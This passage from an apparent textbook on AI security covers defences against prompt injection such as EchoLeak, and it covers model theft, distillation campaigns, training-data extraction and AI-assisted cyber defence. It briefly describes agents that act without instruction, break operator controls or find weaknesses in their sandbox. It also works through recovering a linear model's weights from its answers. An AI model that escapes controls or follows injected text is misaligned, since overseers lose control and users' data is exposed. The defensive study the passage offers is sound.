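Training and filtering are still worth having. Nasr and colleagues consider filters useful against careless or opportunistic attackers, who may make up most of the traffic. The joint guidance also recommends filters, and describes controls on inputs as a partial mitigation. Many successful attacks look harmless out of context, so a filter strict enough to block them all would also block a good deal of genuine mail.

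Reddy and Gujral suggest wrapping outsiders' text in tags and instructing the model never to follow instructions inside them. They think strict separation could have blocked EchoLeak, and it might have stopped that particular email. But one of the prompt defences that Nasr's team beat more than 95% of the time also relied on marking text by trust level. Tags make attacks less likely to succeed but don't reliably prevent them, because the same model still processes both the trusted and untrusted text to determine its next action.

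Apostol Vassilev, who works on NIST's taxonomy, told SC Media that its 2025 edition set out the theoretical barriers to robust AI so that organisations would look for other ways to harden their infrastructure. The newer draft, SP 2400-102, which he wrote with Hamin and others, covers methods for managing the consequences of attacks. In August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models had acted without permission, the NCSC similarly told organisations not to rely solely on safeguards built into a model or agent framework, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. A security team should therefore assume that some hostile email will eventually work, and decide in advance how much that email will be able to do.

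### Limiting what a successful attack can do

The EchoLeak attack needed text from an outsider, a model that followed it, access to confidential data, and a way to send that data out. Training and filters can make the model less likely to follow such text. The lender can control the other three conditions with ordinary software and permissions, which do not depend on how the model interprets the text.

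**Least privilege** means giving an agent only the access its task requires. If the lender's customer assistant runs under a staff account that can open all 200,000 customer files, one successful injection could expose any of them. If the assistant instead runs with the signed-in customer's permissions, a malicious document uploaded by that customer can expose only their own file.

An agent's access should also be short-lived. Under the joint guidance, each agent should have its own identity, and software should check its permissions every time it uses a tool. In another of the guidance's scenarios, a support agent keeps using permissions the company granted at start-up, so an attacker who compromises one component can use them long afterwards. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the NCSC also advises using temporary credentials where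 possible and revoking elevated access as soon as a task ends.

**Separating untrusted content** works best when the agent with the tools never receives the outsider's text. The lender could have one model read customers' emails with no access to anything else. That model may pass on only an account number, a date and a request type from a fixed list. Ordinary software checks those fields, and a second model acts on them. A hostile email could still cause the first model to pass on a wrong date, but it could not give the second model a new instruction or an address to send data to. Staff would have to answer requests that don't fit the list.

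A simpler control keeps outsiders' emails out of any answer that draws on confidential files. Reddy and Gujral say that Microsoft reportedly added such options to Copilot after EchoLeak. The drawback is that the email an employee needs may well come from outside the company.

**Approval for irreversible actions** lets a person review what the model has decided to do before it takes effect. If an agent drafts an email to a new recipient, the employee should see the full address and text before it is sent. The software should take these from the message itself, because a manipulated agent could misdescribe it. The joint guidance suggests approval by several agents for moderate stakes, and by a person as well for high stakes. Using several agents adds less protection if they all read the same hostile text. People also stop reading requests if they have too many to approve.

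Requiring approval for actions would not have stopped EchoLeak unless Microsoft had treated displaying an image as an action. The data left because a program tried to display an image, not because anyone asked Copilot to send it. A list of actions that need approval should therefore include anything that makes a computer contact an outside address.

**Sandboxing** runs the agent in a restricted environment, so that it can reach only the files and network addresses its task needs. The NCSC recommends blocking network connections by default where possible and allowing only the required ones. This can still fail, as in EchoLeak, where the data left through an allowed Microsoft service. The lender therefore has to check whether an outsider could use any approved service to pass data on. The NCSC also warns that agents may find weaknesses in the sandbox itself.

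**Logs** can help staff stop a leak sooner and identify whom to warn, though they don't prevent the first leak. The joint guidance recommends recording agents' inputs, outputs, tool use and internal steps, and denying agents write access to the logs. For a hosted assistant, the supplier may hold the only useful record, as in the Deep Research case, so the contract should give the lender access to it. The agencies admit that agents' logs are long and repetitive, so staff may struggle to find the event that matters.

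These controls make an agent slower and less capable, which the six agencies accept in their official advice. They tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Taken literally, this rules out an assistant that searches an executive's whole mailbox, although such searches are much of the reason companies buy these assistants. A lender that still wants one could start by giving it to a few employees without letting it send messages, and extend its access only after testers have attacked it.

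### Stopping an agent and investigating afterwards

An organisation should be able to "pull the plug" on an agent quickly, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. Disconnecting one laptop may not be enough, so the lender should also be able to revoke all the agent's keys, cut its network access and stop it from contacting the model. The lender should practise this, since a drill may reveal that the agent shares a key with the payments system.

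ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's May workshop worried about reproducing incidents, because an AI system may respond differently under similar conditions. If staff send the suspicious email to the assistant again and nothing happens, that does not show the email was harmless. To investigate, they need the model version, the record of tool calls and the complete original prompt, including every document the assistant had retrieved.

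The lender also needs that record to tell what kind of incident it has had. On 16 October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies published practices for "SI control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and breaks its operator's controls. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an action caused by prompt injection counts as instructed, because an adversary gave the instruction. If the lender's agent emails customer files to a stranger, the leak looks the same whether or not an injection caused it. If one did, the lender must find the hostile text and how it arrived. If there was no such text, the agent departed from its task by itself, and removing emails from the mailbox will not prevent a repeat.

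## Theft of a model

Some attackers want to steal a model or the records it learned from, rather than change its answers. They can copy the weights file, collect the model's answers to copy its behaviour, or use those answers to recover private training data. All three are losses of confidentiality, and the lender's hash check would not detect them because they leave the file unaltered.

### What the owner and the public lose

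Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen model is cheap, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief needs computers to run it and must know its architecture (how its parts fit together), which the weights themselves may reveal.

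The owner of a stolen model also loses control over how it is used. When customers use a model over the internet, the owner can check who they are, filter their requests, keep logs and close accounts. These controls run on the owner's computers, so they do not apply to a thief who runs the model elsewhere. The model may still refuse some requests because of its training, but the thief can fine-tune it until it complies. The owner cannot recall or repair the copy. According to RAND, which cites press reports about Meta and Mistral, at least one leading model, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly by 2024.

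When a powerful model is stolen, the public bears much of the loss, because criminals could use the copy for hacking with nobody monitoring them. A stolen copy of the lender's scoring model would be less dangerous, but a fraudster could use it to test a million invented applications privately and submit only one that the model approves.

If a competitor copies only a model's behaviour, the owner is still the only one with the weights but may lose customers and its technical lead. The risk to the public depends on which safeguards the competitor adds. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that models copied this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. That is plausible, but the post reports no tests of the copies.

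When private training data leaks, the leak first harms the people in the records. If the lender fine-tuned its chat assistant on old customer letters, the assistant might reveal a borrower's debts to a stranger. The lender could face regulatory action and lawsuits even though the model still worked.

### Thirty-eight routes and five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including staff from AI companies and national security agencies, and compiled 38 ways to steal weights. Many would work against any company. An attacker might exploit outdated software, crack a password or find a forgotten copy of the weights on a less protected server. Seven are physical, from direct access to a machine to a military takeover. Five rely on people, for example through bribery, extortion or a spy who applies for a job. Another five are specific to AI, such as a prompt that makes the surrounding software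 run the attacker's code. Attackers have already used the vast majority of the 38 against real systems.

An attacker can steal a model through the least protected route, so every route needs strong protection. Encrypting the weights file, for example, does not stop an employee who has the key. RAND therefore groups controls into five security levels, SL1 to SL5, and defines each level by the kind of attacker it should stop. Each level includes all the controls of the levels below it.

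| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the controls it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, a record of every copy, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
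| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data built into hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, eight independent layers |

Protecting the model from the lender's contractor, who has a valid password, requires SL3. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

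The levels are based on expert judgement, and the experts agreed less about the higher ones. Some thought that SL3's controls would stop every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or impractical. Software that lets more researchers use a model without being able to copy its weights would ease that dispute.

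In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve. It also thought that off-the-shelf products could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. But companies that sell access to their models online cannot simply disconnect the computers that hold the weights.

### What developers claim about their security

Developers' public claims are hard to match to this scale. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had activated its ASL-3 protections with the release of Claude Opus 4. It designed the security measures mainly to stop sophisticated non-state attackers, an aim similar to SL3's. But ASL-3 is Anthropic's own standard, and Anthropic itself decided that it had met the standard.

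*Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the speaker's personal estimates of developers' security levels because the real ones are not public. The speaker also says that researchers' laptops sometimes still hold model weights. A company that allows this fails a basic SL2 requirement, even if it has more advanced controls.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the framework to the techniques that improve AI systems. These are harder to protect than weights because an employee can reveal some of them in a brief conversation. RAND says only that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures for the lower levels.

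Ordinary security certificates also do not show whether a developer meets a given RAND level. The Foundation for American Innovation examined widely used standards, including ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, to find where their assumptions fail in AI data centres. A claimed level is the developer's own assessment unless an outside team has tested the controls from the inside and published its findings.

### Where the weights are exposed in a data centre

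NIST's draft SP 800-239 covers the computers that run large models. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) divides an AI data centre into four zones. A customer's question enters through the access zone, where a gateway checks it and passes it on. The computing zone contains the accelerators, the specialised chips that run the model. The storage zone holds the weights file and the training data, and administrators control everything from the management zone.

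Encryption protects the weights file in the storage zone, but the chips ordinarily have to work with decrypted weights. An intruder who can read the chips' memory while they do so can copy the model. On shared hardware, if the operator does not clear a chip's memory between customers, the next customer may find remnants of sensitive data. Each server also has a small separate processor that lets administrators control it remotely, even when the operating system is not running. An intruder who takes over that processor may bypass the security software on the server.

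Confidential computing protects a model's weights in memory. The hardware keeps data encrypted and isolated while the chips work on it, so even the data centre's operator cannot read it. The model's owner can withhold the decryption key until the hardware proves it is running approved software. RAND's experts strongly favoured the technique in 2024 but did not consider it ready for production. Guo and Tomlinson now recommend it, partly because customers, model owners and data-centre operators share equipment without fully trusting one another. Confidential computing does not help if the approved software has a flaw that leaks the weights.

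Guo and Tomlinson also recommend zero trust, which means continuously checking every user, device and program instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. They say this prevents theft of the model even when an attacker has compromised one component. This claim is too strong, because the compromised component might have permission to read the weights.

Limiting outgoing data makes a large model slow to steal. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte, and the service sends out 10,000 tokens of text a second at about 4 bytes each, or 40,000 bytes a second. If the owner caps outgoing data at twice that rate, a thief could use the other 40,000 bytes a second. Copying the weights would then take 1,000,000,000,000 ÷ 40,000 = 25 million seconds, or about 290 days. Compression would shorten this, but staff would still have months to notice. A cap would not protect the lender's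 scoring model, because if it has 100 weights, an employee could copy them onto a sheet of paper.

RAND's experts also disagreed about these limits. Some thought they would be very useful and barely affect customers, while others expected them to be ineffective and disruptive.

The NIST draft leaves buildings, power and cooling, staff and the supply chain mainly to a related project, so a data centre could follow the draft's recommendations and still be vulnerable to many of the physical and human routes of attack that RAND identifies. Comments on the draft closed on 25 September 2026. Private companies don't have to follow it, but Mondaq expects that the final version could be included in government procurement rules and commercial contracts.

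### Recovering a linear model from its answers

Every control so far protects the file, but some models reveal their weights through their answers. The lender's simple scoring model had two inputs, income and debt, both in tens of thousands of dollars. A competitor who knows only that the model is linear can write it as:

score = w₁ × income + w₂ × debt + b

The competitor does not know the weights w₁ and w₂ or the intercept b. If the lender's website returns exact scores, three invented applications are enough to find them.

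| Income | Debt | Score returned | What the competitor learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | b = −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.0 | w₁ = 0.0 − (−0.5) = 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | −1.5 | w₂ = −1.5 − (−0.5) = −1.0 |

The competitor now has the lender's exact formula. The same method recovers a linear model with n inputs from n + 1 answers. An application with every input at zero reveals the intercept, and n more, each with a single input set to 1, reveal the weights. With fewer answers, the competitor has fewer equations than unknowns, so many different models fit.

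The applications must also be chosen so that no score can be predicted from the others. If the competitor tried (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), the scores would be −0.5, −1.0 and −1.5. The third could be predicted from the first two, so the competitor would learn that w₁ + w₂ = −0.5 but not the value of either weight.

Many scoring models return a probability p instead of a score. If the model uses the common logistic formula, p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score)), the competitor can recover the score as ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) and continue as before.

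Rounding gives limited protection if the lender accepts implausible values. If the lender rounds scores to the nearest 0.1, each answer is off by up to 0.05, and each weight in the table by up to 0.1. But the competitor can enter an income of 100, which means $1 million, and divide the change in the score by 100, which reduces the error in that weight to at most 0.001. The lender should therefore reject implausible values as well as round its scores.

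If the lender reveals only whether it approved each loan, the competitor needs many more applications and can recover the decision boundary but not the scale of the scores. Explanations to refused applicants may reveal more about the model than the decisions alone.

This algebra does not work for a large language model. It may have billions of weights arranged in layers, and each answer depends on long chains of multiplication and other operations, so the answers do not provide simple linear equations. Different weights can also produce identical behaviour. For example, swapping two internal units along with all their connections would not change any answers. The service also usually returns words, often chosen partly at random, instead of exact numbers.

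### Training an imitation

A competitor can make a similar language model without the original's weights by sending the original many prompts, saving the answers and training another model on the prompt-answer pairs. This is called distillation, a normal technique that developers also use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic objects to competitors who do it without permission, through fraudulent accounts.

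Competitors can also collect a model's reasoning and its grades for answers. Anthropic says that some prompts asked its Claude models to write out the reasoning behind a completed response step by step. A competitor could then train a model to imitate the reasoning as well as the answer. Other prompts had Claude grade answers against criteria, and a developer can use such grades as rewards when training its own model with reinforcement learning.

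RAND lists model extraction and distillation as separate ways to steal a model, while Guo and Tomlinson treat the two terms as interchangeable. The difference matters to the lender because someone who extracts its linear model has the exact formula, whereas someone who distils a language model has an imitation that may fail where the original succeeds.

### Anthropic's account of the campaigns

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used resellers that ran networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated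 customers.

Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, details attached to requests, clues in the infrastructure they used and, in some cases, corroboration from industry partners. It claims it traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

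These are Anthropic's own claims, and its post does not include the logs that would let others check them. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since it supports restrictions on chip exports to China and argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for them. According to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the competitors' gains "meaningful" and "substantial", but the company could not measure them precisely. The three companies had not replied to Fox News when it published. OpenAI had already accused DeepSeek of the same practice in 2025, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026).

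By September Anthropic was reporting distillation on a much larger scale. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists distillation among seven kinds of misuse the company had disrupted since December 2025. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with traffic peaking at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

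At that peak, each account averaged up to about 860 exchanges a day. In the campaigns Anthropic reported in February, which lasted weeks or months, each account averaged about 670 exchanges in total. A developer that looks only for a sudden rise in new accounts could therefore miss a large campaign that uses fewer accounts more intensively.

### How the US government responded

The White House made a similar accusation in April. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). PC Gamer reported that the government planned to share information with American AI companies and help them coordinate, and that the Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander".

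*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published in September by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and says the Chinese government was probably aware of their activities. It also describes distillation as the core of these companies' AI development. The number of exchanges with US models cannot establish this claim, because it does not show how much those models' answers contributed to the finished Chinese models.

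The advisory supports Anthropic's general account, but at least one detail looks wrong. It says DeepSeek distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, and lists GPT-5 among the sources. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after that period and months after R1 came out. The apparent mistake does not refute the broader accusation, but it is a reason not to treat every item in the advisory as established.

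The agencies recommend that developers detect suspicious accounts and prompts, share information with other companies, and subtly alter answers to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training.

The last of these could harm honest customers. If a developer has a million honest business accounts and its detector wrongly flags 0.1% of them, 1,000 customers would get worse answers without being told. If the lender were one of them, its chat assistant might mislead borrowers, and the lender's own tests might not reveal why. A developer that uses this control should measure the false-positive rate and give customers a way to challenge a flag, so that its security measure doesn't create a problem for their responsible AI programmes.

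### Recovering private training data

A language model learns to predict the next token, and sometimes the easiest way to do so is to memorise a passage, especially one that appears many times in the training data. If the lender had fine-tuned its assistant on customer letters, an attacker could type the opening words of a standard letter and ask the assistant to continue. Most continuations would be invented, so the attacker would look for those to which the model assigns unusually high probability, which suggests that the text was in its training data.

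In 2021, Carlini and colleagues recovered real people's names, phone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Their result does not show how often today's models leak data. Guo and Tomlinson point out that it can be difficult to prove that a model has not memorised or leaked sensitive information.

An attacker may also learn whether a person's record was in the training data without recovering any text. If a model is noticeably more confident about one borrower's record than about similar records it was not trained on, it was probably trained on that borrower's record. When the dataset contains only people who defaulted, learning that someone is in it reveals their default, which is enough to harm them.

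The safest control is to leave private details out of the training data. The lender could replace names and account numbers before fine-tuning, remove duplicate letters, and have ordinary software fetch a customer's details only after that customer signs in.

When a model has to learn from private records, developers can use differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit the influence of any one record. Let M be the training procedure, D and D′ two datasets that differ by one record, and S any set of possible resulting models. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every S:

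P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

With ε = 0.1, including one borrower's record can make any result at most about 11% more likely, so an attacker can learn little about whether the record was included. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise, which usually makes the model less accurate. Small groups may lose the most accuracy because the model has few of their records to learn from, so the lender should compare error rates between groups again after adding noise.

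### Matching controls to routes

A developer could reach SL5 and still have competitors distil its model, because they use the same entrance as paying customers.

| Control | Copying the weights | Copying behaviour by query | Recovering training data from answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few copies and few people with access | Leaves fewer machines and people to attack | Does not help | Does not help |
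| Hardware-protected computation | Hides the weights while the chips use them | Does not help | Does not help |
| Limits on outgoing data | Slow the theft of a large file | Help little, since the answers are normal traffic | Help little, since a private record is short |
| Rate limits on queries | Do not help against theft of the file | Force the attacker to use more accounts or more time | Reduce the number of attempts |
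| Account verification | Does not help against theft of the file | Makes extra accounts harder to get | Helps staff trace an attacker |
| Query monitoring | Does not help against theft of the file | Can reveal coordinated requests | Can reveal repeated attempts to extract text |
| Removing private details before training | Does not help | Does not help | Leaves less to recover |

Rate limits and account verification work best together. If Anthropic had allowed each account only 100 exchanges a day, a campaign of 3 million exchanges a day would have needed 30,000 accounts. That is not far above the 20,000 that one reseller network had already managed, so the limit would do little to stop the campaign if new accounts were easy to open. It would also inconvenience honest customers who run agents, which can make hundreds of requests a day.

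The lender can set much stricter limits, because few people have a good reason to apply for a loan every day. If its model has 100 inputs and returns exact scores, a competitor needs 101 answers to copy it. If the lender allows each verified person one application a month, a competitor acting alone would need more than eight years to collect them, but one with 101 accomplices could do so within a month.

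Monitoring has to compare requests across accounts, because a single request may look harmless. Anthropic's example is a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst. Many customers might send such a prompt, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest distillation. The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory also recommends watching for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance. Because distillers spread their requests across several providers, one company's logs may contain only part of a campaign.

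Those logs can contain customers' confidential questions, and an intruder who cannot reach the weights might steal the logs instead if they are less protected. The developer must protect them too, and should decide how long to keep them and who may read them.

### When the weights are public

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. RAND points out that protecting individual copies then serves no purpose. Users run the model on their own computers, so the developer can't limit how many questions they ask or close their accounts. Because the developer also can't take the weights back, it has to decide before release whether the model is safe to use without those controls.

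Integrity still matters for a public model. If the lender downloads one, it needs to check that nobody has replaced the file with a backdoored version, which it can do using the publisher's signature. It then has to protect its own copy from unauthorised changes. If it fine-tunes the model on customer letters, it creates new weights that nobody else holds and that may contain private data, so it has to keep those weights confidential even though the original model is public.

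## How AI is used for cyber defence

The lender has laptops, payroll files and staff accounts to protect, as well as its models. It can use AI to help, which NIST's draft profile calls "Defend". Its threat detector already does part of this work.

A security team looks for weaknesses before anyone exploits them, watches for unusual activity, sorts the alerts, investigates the serious ones, responds to attacks and repairs the damage. AI can help at each step, but it needs different information for each one.

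| Step | What the AI receives | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Find weaknesses | Source code, settings, lists of installed software | Likely flaws, inputs that prove them, draft repairs |
| Detect unusual activity | Records of logins, running programs, opened files and network connections | A score for each event, and an alert if the score is high |
| Sort alerts | The alert, the user's role, the machine's importance, earlier alerts | A ranked queue, with related alerts grouped together |
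| Investigate | Logs from several systems, suspicious files and emails | A timeline, explanations of unfamiliar code, suggested searches |
| Respond | The findings and a list of permitted actions | A recommendation, or an action such as locking an account |
| Recover | The timeline, backups and records of changes | An order for restoring systems, a draft incident report |

Suppose an intruder logs in at 3 a.m. with a payroll clerk's stolen password and runs a script that copies files. The detector gives the login a high score because it falls outside the clerk's usual hours. A second model moves the alert up the queue because the clerk can open everyone's salary records. A language model explains the script in plain English and suggests which logs to search next. An analyst, or software with permission to act, then locks the account.

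*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes two main types of detection. Signature detection looks for behaviour already defined as bad, so it suits known attacks but has trouble with new ones. Anomaly detection learns what is normal for each user or machine and flags departures from it. It may catch an intruder using a clerk's password, but it may also flag the clerk for working late before a holiday.

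### Why most alerts are false

Suppose the lender's systems record 1,000,000 events a day and 20 of them are malicious. The detector catches 95% of malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% (its false-positive rate) of harmless ones.

True alerts: 20 × 0.95 = 19

False alerts: 999,980 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Share of alerts that are real: 19 ÷ 1,019 ≈ 1.9%

Axelsson analysed a similar case, a small network with a few dozen users and two attempted intrusions a day that each left ten records. The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem:

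P(I | A) = P(I) × P(A | I) ÷ [P(I) × P(A | I) + P(¬I) × P(A | ¬I)]

Here I means that an event is part of an intrusion, ¬I that it is harmless, and A that the detector raises an alert. P(I | A) is the chance that an alert signals a real intrusion, P(A | I) is the detection rate, and P(A | ¬I) is the false-positive rate. P(I) is the base rate, here 20 in 1,000,000. People who hear "95% detection" often forget how rare intrusions are, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

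| Detection rate | False-positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.1% | 19 | 1,000 | 1.9% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 20 | 1,000 | 2.0% |
| 95% | 0.01% | 19 | 100 | 16% |
| 95% | 0.001% | 19 | 10 | 66% |
| 70% | 0.001% | 14 | 10 | 58% |

The false-positive rate matters most. Cutting it tenfold raises the share of alerts that are real to 16%, whereas perfect detection would add one true alert a day and barely change the share. A detector that misses 30% of malicious events still gives analysts a far better queue if it rarely flags harmless ones.

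The lender learns even less from a claim about accuracy. This detector classifies 99.9% of events correctly, but a detector that never raised an alert would classify 99.998% correctly.

If an analyst needs ten minutes for each alert, 1,019 alerts take about 170 hours, or a full day's work for 21 people. Axelsson expected staff to start ignoring the alarm long before that. He cites studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, which suggest that most people stop trusting an alarm when half its warnings are false.

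The team does not have to catch every malicious event, because an intrusion usually leaves several traces. If an intrusion left ten traces and a detector had an independent 50% chance of catching each one, it would miss all ten in about one in 1,000 such intrusions. The lender could therefore accept a lower detection rate per event in exchange for fewer false alerts. In practice the misses are not independent, since an intruder who knows how to avoid one alert can probably avoid similar ones.

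AI can also sort the alerts. Suppose an assistant reads all 1,019 and closes those it classifies as harmless. If it closes 95% of the false alerts and wrongly closes 5% of the true ones, analysts receive about 18 true alerts and 50 false ones. More than a quarter of these alerts are true, and analysts can check the whole queue in 11 hours instead of 170.

The assistant would also close a real alert about once a day. If a person rechecked a random 50 of the 951 alerts closed each day, the sample would include a real one only about once every 19 days. The lender would need months of such checks to estimate how often its assistant dismisses an attack.

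### Trials with security analysts

Most of the evidence that AI assistants help analysts comes from companies that sell such assistants. Microsoft researchers randomly assigned participants to work with or without the company's Security Copilot on four tasks, including summarising an incident and explaining a script. Microsoft reported that novices who used the assistant were 26% faster and 44% more accurate, while experienced analysts who used it were 22% faster but 7% more accurate.

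Random assignment makes it likely that the assistant caused the difference. But Microsoft chose the tasks, and participants worked in a test environment without a live attack or a queue of 1,000 alerts.

Bono, Grana and Xu, also of Microsoft, studied live operations in *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024). They found that adopting generative AI was associated with a drop of about 30% in the average time to resolve an incident, but they acknowledge that they could not rule out other causes. For example, a company that buys an assistant may be hiring analysts at the same time.

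The vendor Dropzone AI commissioned a test with 148 analysts, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published it in 2025. Analysts who used Dropzone's product finished investigations 45% to 61% faster and were 22% to 29% more accurate.

These studies measured speed and accuracy, not how many intrusions the teams stopped. An analyst who accepts the assistant's summary can close a false alert in one minute instead of ten, but would close a real one as quickly if the summary wrongly called it false. Before buying an assistant, the lender could include deliberately wrong summaries in a trial and count how many its analysts notice.

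### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

AI that finds and repairs software flaws was tested more openly in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, held in August 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park et al., 2026) analysed the teams' code, the competition database and the results. The seven finalists, from 42 original entrants, built systems that had to work for about 143 hours without human help. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

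The organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs written in C and Java. They wrote most of them by hand, basing them on past flaws, so that the language models could not have memorised them. A system earned points for an input that triggered a flaw, for example by crashing the program, and more points for a patch that removed the flaw without breaking anything else. Late answers earned fewer points, and frequent wrong answers reduced a team's score.

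Together, the teams in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (DARPA, 2025). They submitted patches in 45 minutes on average. The announcement also describes the 68% as a share of the flaws found, but it is the share of all 63, and the teams patched 80% of the 54 they found. No single system did this well, so a company that adopts one of them should expect weaker results.

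The teams also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the teams had patched 12.

DARPA's figure of about $152 per task is easy to mistake for the cost per flaw. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts every successful proof, patch, assessment of a reported flaw or bundle of linked findings as a task, and several teams could earn successes for the same flaw. The presentation gives total spending as $359,000, which comes to about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws that teams patched, although the money also paid for finding the real flaws.

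Language models helped most with flaws that older methods struggle to find. Fuzzing, the standard method, feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it fail. In Zhang and colleagues' laboratory runs, fuzzing alone found 34 of the 63 flaws. Six teams each found between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing had missed. Many of these either required an input in a complicated format, which a language model could work out from the source code, or were in a recent change that the system could study directly.

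The ranking mostly reflects how reliably the systems ran. Team Atlanta won with 393 points against 219 for the runner-up, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to stability. One program needed about a terabyte of disk space to build, which probably stalled two rival systems. The researchers think a system using only basic techniques could have reached the top three if it had run reliably.

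Automatic checks missed many faulty patches. Zhang and colleagues also tested two simpler patching tools, one of them Anthropic's general coding agent, Claude Code. Experts rejected 38% of Claude Code's patches and 46% of the other tool's, although all of them had passed the checks. Some patches stopped an endless loop by imposing an arbitrary limit instead of removing its cause. Another prevented a crash in an image library but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. The two top-ranked teams did better, but 16% and 21% of their patches were wrong.

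Patches are harder to check than flaws, because a crash is clear evidence that a flaw is real, but there is no equally clear evidence that a patch is right. If the lender's AI tool proposed 100 patches at the top teams' error rates, about 16 to 21 would be wrong, so developers who know the software would have to review all 100.

Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *OSS-CRS* that all seven systems remained largely unusable outside their original teams after the competition, because each depended on competition infrastructure that no longer exists. They moved the winning system to a framework that runs on ordinary computers and found 10 previously unknown bugs, three of them highly severe, in eight open-source projects.

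### More flaws than teams can fix

In 2026 general-purpose frontier models began to find real software flaws in large numbers. Anthropic and Mozilla reported that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Mozilla's Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. Computer Weekly's *National cyber shield could be ready in five years* describes Anthropic's later model, Claude Mythos, as able to find thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software.

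The UK's NCSC has a similar effort for government code, Project DROMOS. Its pilot found hundreds of potential issues, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. Someone still has to confirm that each issue is real and decide how serious it is.

If a tool gives the lender 300 such issues and its developers can check and repair 20 a week, the work will take 15 weeks. The lender must also install other companies' patches, and attackers can use a published patch to find the flaw it fixes. The NCSC reported in 2025 that the time between a flaw being disclosed and being exploited had already shrunk to days, according to Computer Weekly. The agency has since warned of a "patch wave", in which new flaws emerge faster than most organisations can fix them, The Record reported.

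The lender may therefore gain more from faster patching than from another tool that finds flaws. AI can also help with patching by matching a new flaw to the machines that run the affected software and testing the patch on a copy of one of those machines.

### What attackers do with AI

Attackers use the same models as defenders, and NIST's "Thwart" area addresses this concern. TechRadar's *Agentic attacks demand agentic defenses*, written by a security vendor's chief technology officer, repeats Anthropic's estimate that AI agents did 80% to 90% of the work in a single espionage campaign. Anthropic also developed the model that the attackers used in that campaign.

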